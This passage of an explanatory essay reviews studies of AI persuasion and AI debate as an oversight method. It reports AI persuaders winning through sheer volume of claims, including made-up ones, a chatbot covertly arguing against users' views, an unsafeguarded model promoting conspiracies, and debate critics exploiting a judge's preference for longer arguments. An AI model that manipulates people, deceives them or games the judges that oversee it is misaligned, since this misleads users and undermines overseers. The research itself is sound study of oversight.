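AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds, so it matters whether hearing two of them argue opposite sides leaves a person's view unchanged. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's opinion or raise money for charity. On British policy issues, AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

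The AI systems' advantage came from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human debater's message length and typing speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A receiver who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would give little weight to claims from a source that was often wrong.

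Much of AI's persuasive effect wears off. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again, mostly after about ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Reaching people is also difficult. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views for eight weeks moved them only about a tenth as far as one open conversation did. Neither finding is very reassuring for an overseer, because she has to read the arguments and decide soon afterwards.

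A lone persuader gains little, on average, from having the truth on its side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference between the sizes of these effects was small enough to be due to chance. If the effects of two such persuaders added up, a person who heard both would end up roughly where she began.

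Hearing the other side can more than reverse the effect of a misleading argument. In a study by Costello and colleagues, everyone who had heard an AI argue for a theory then had a second conversation, which corrected the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the researchers had also told these people that the first AI had misled them, and the truthful side spoke last, so the two sides did not compete on equal terms.

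The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a better test because both sides spoke on equal terms. We can calculate from their figures how often each kind of argument changed someone's answer.

| What the person heard | Changed a wrong answer after hearing the case against it | Changed a right answer after hearing the case against it |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 75% | 51% |
| Two opposed advisers | 45% | 15% |

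When an opponent argued the other side, the case for the truth lost about two fifths of its power to change answers, and the case for a falsehood lost about seven tenths. The two sides' effects partly cancelled out, leaving a net shift towards the truth. The advisers in this experiment could cite reference material on each claim, which probably helped the truthful side. Without it, the two sides' effects might cancel out more evenly.

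AI judges don't always behave this way. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a belief about a topic, debate tended to reinforce it. Accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent among judges given a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent among those given a false one. Because each judge was given arguments for both sides, it seems to have been free to accept the side it already favoured.

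Opposed persuaders can also compete on volume, as in the example of the padded log. In early versions of the DeepMind experiment, critiques had no length limit and grew much longer. The critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that volume sways people too, although nobody in their study heard both sides.

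Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by penalising critiques longer than a fixed limit of between 50 and 150 words. The solver's accuracy then held up. A critique that short can point out an arithmetic slip, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a judge who couldn't have found it herself.
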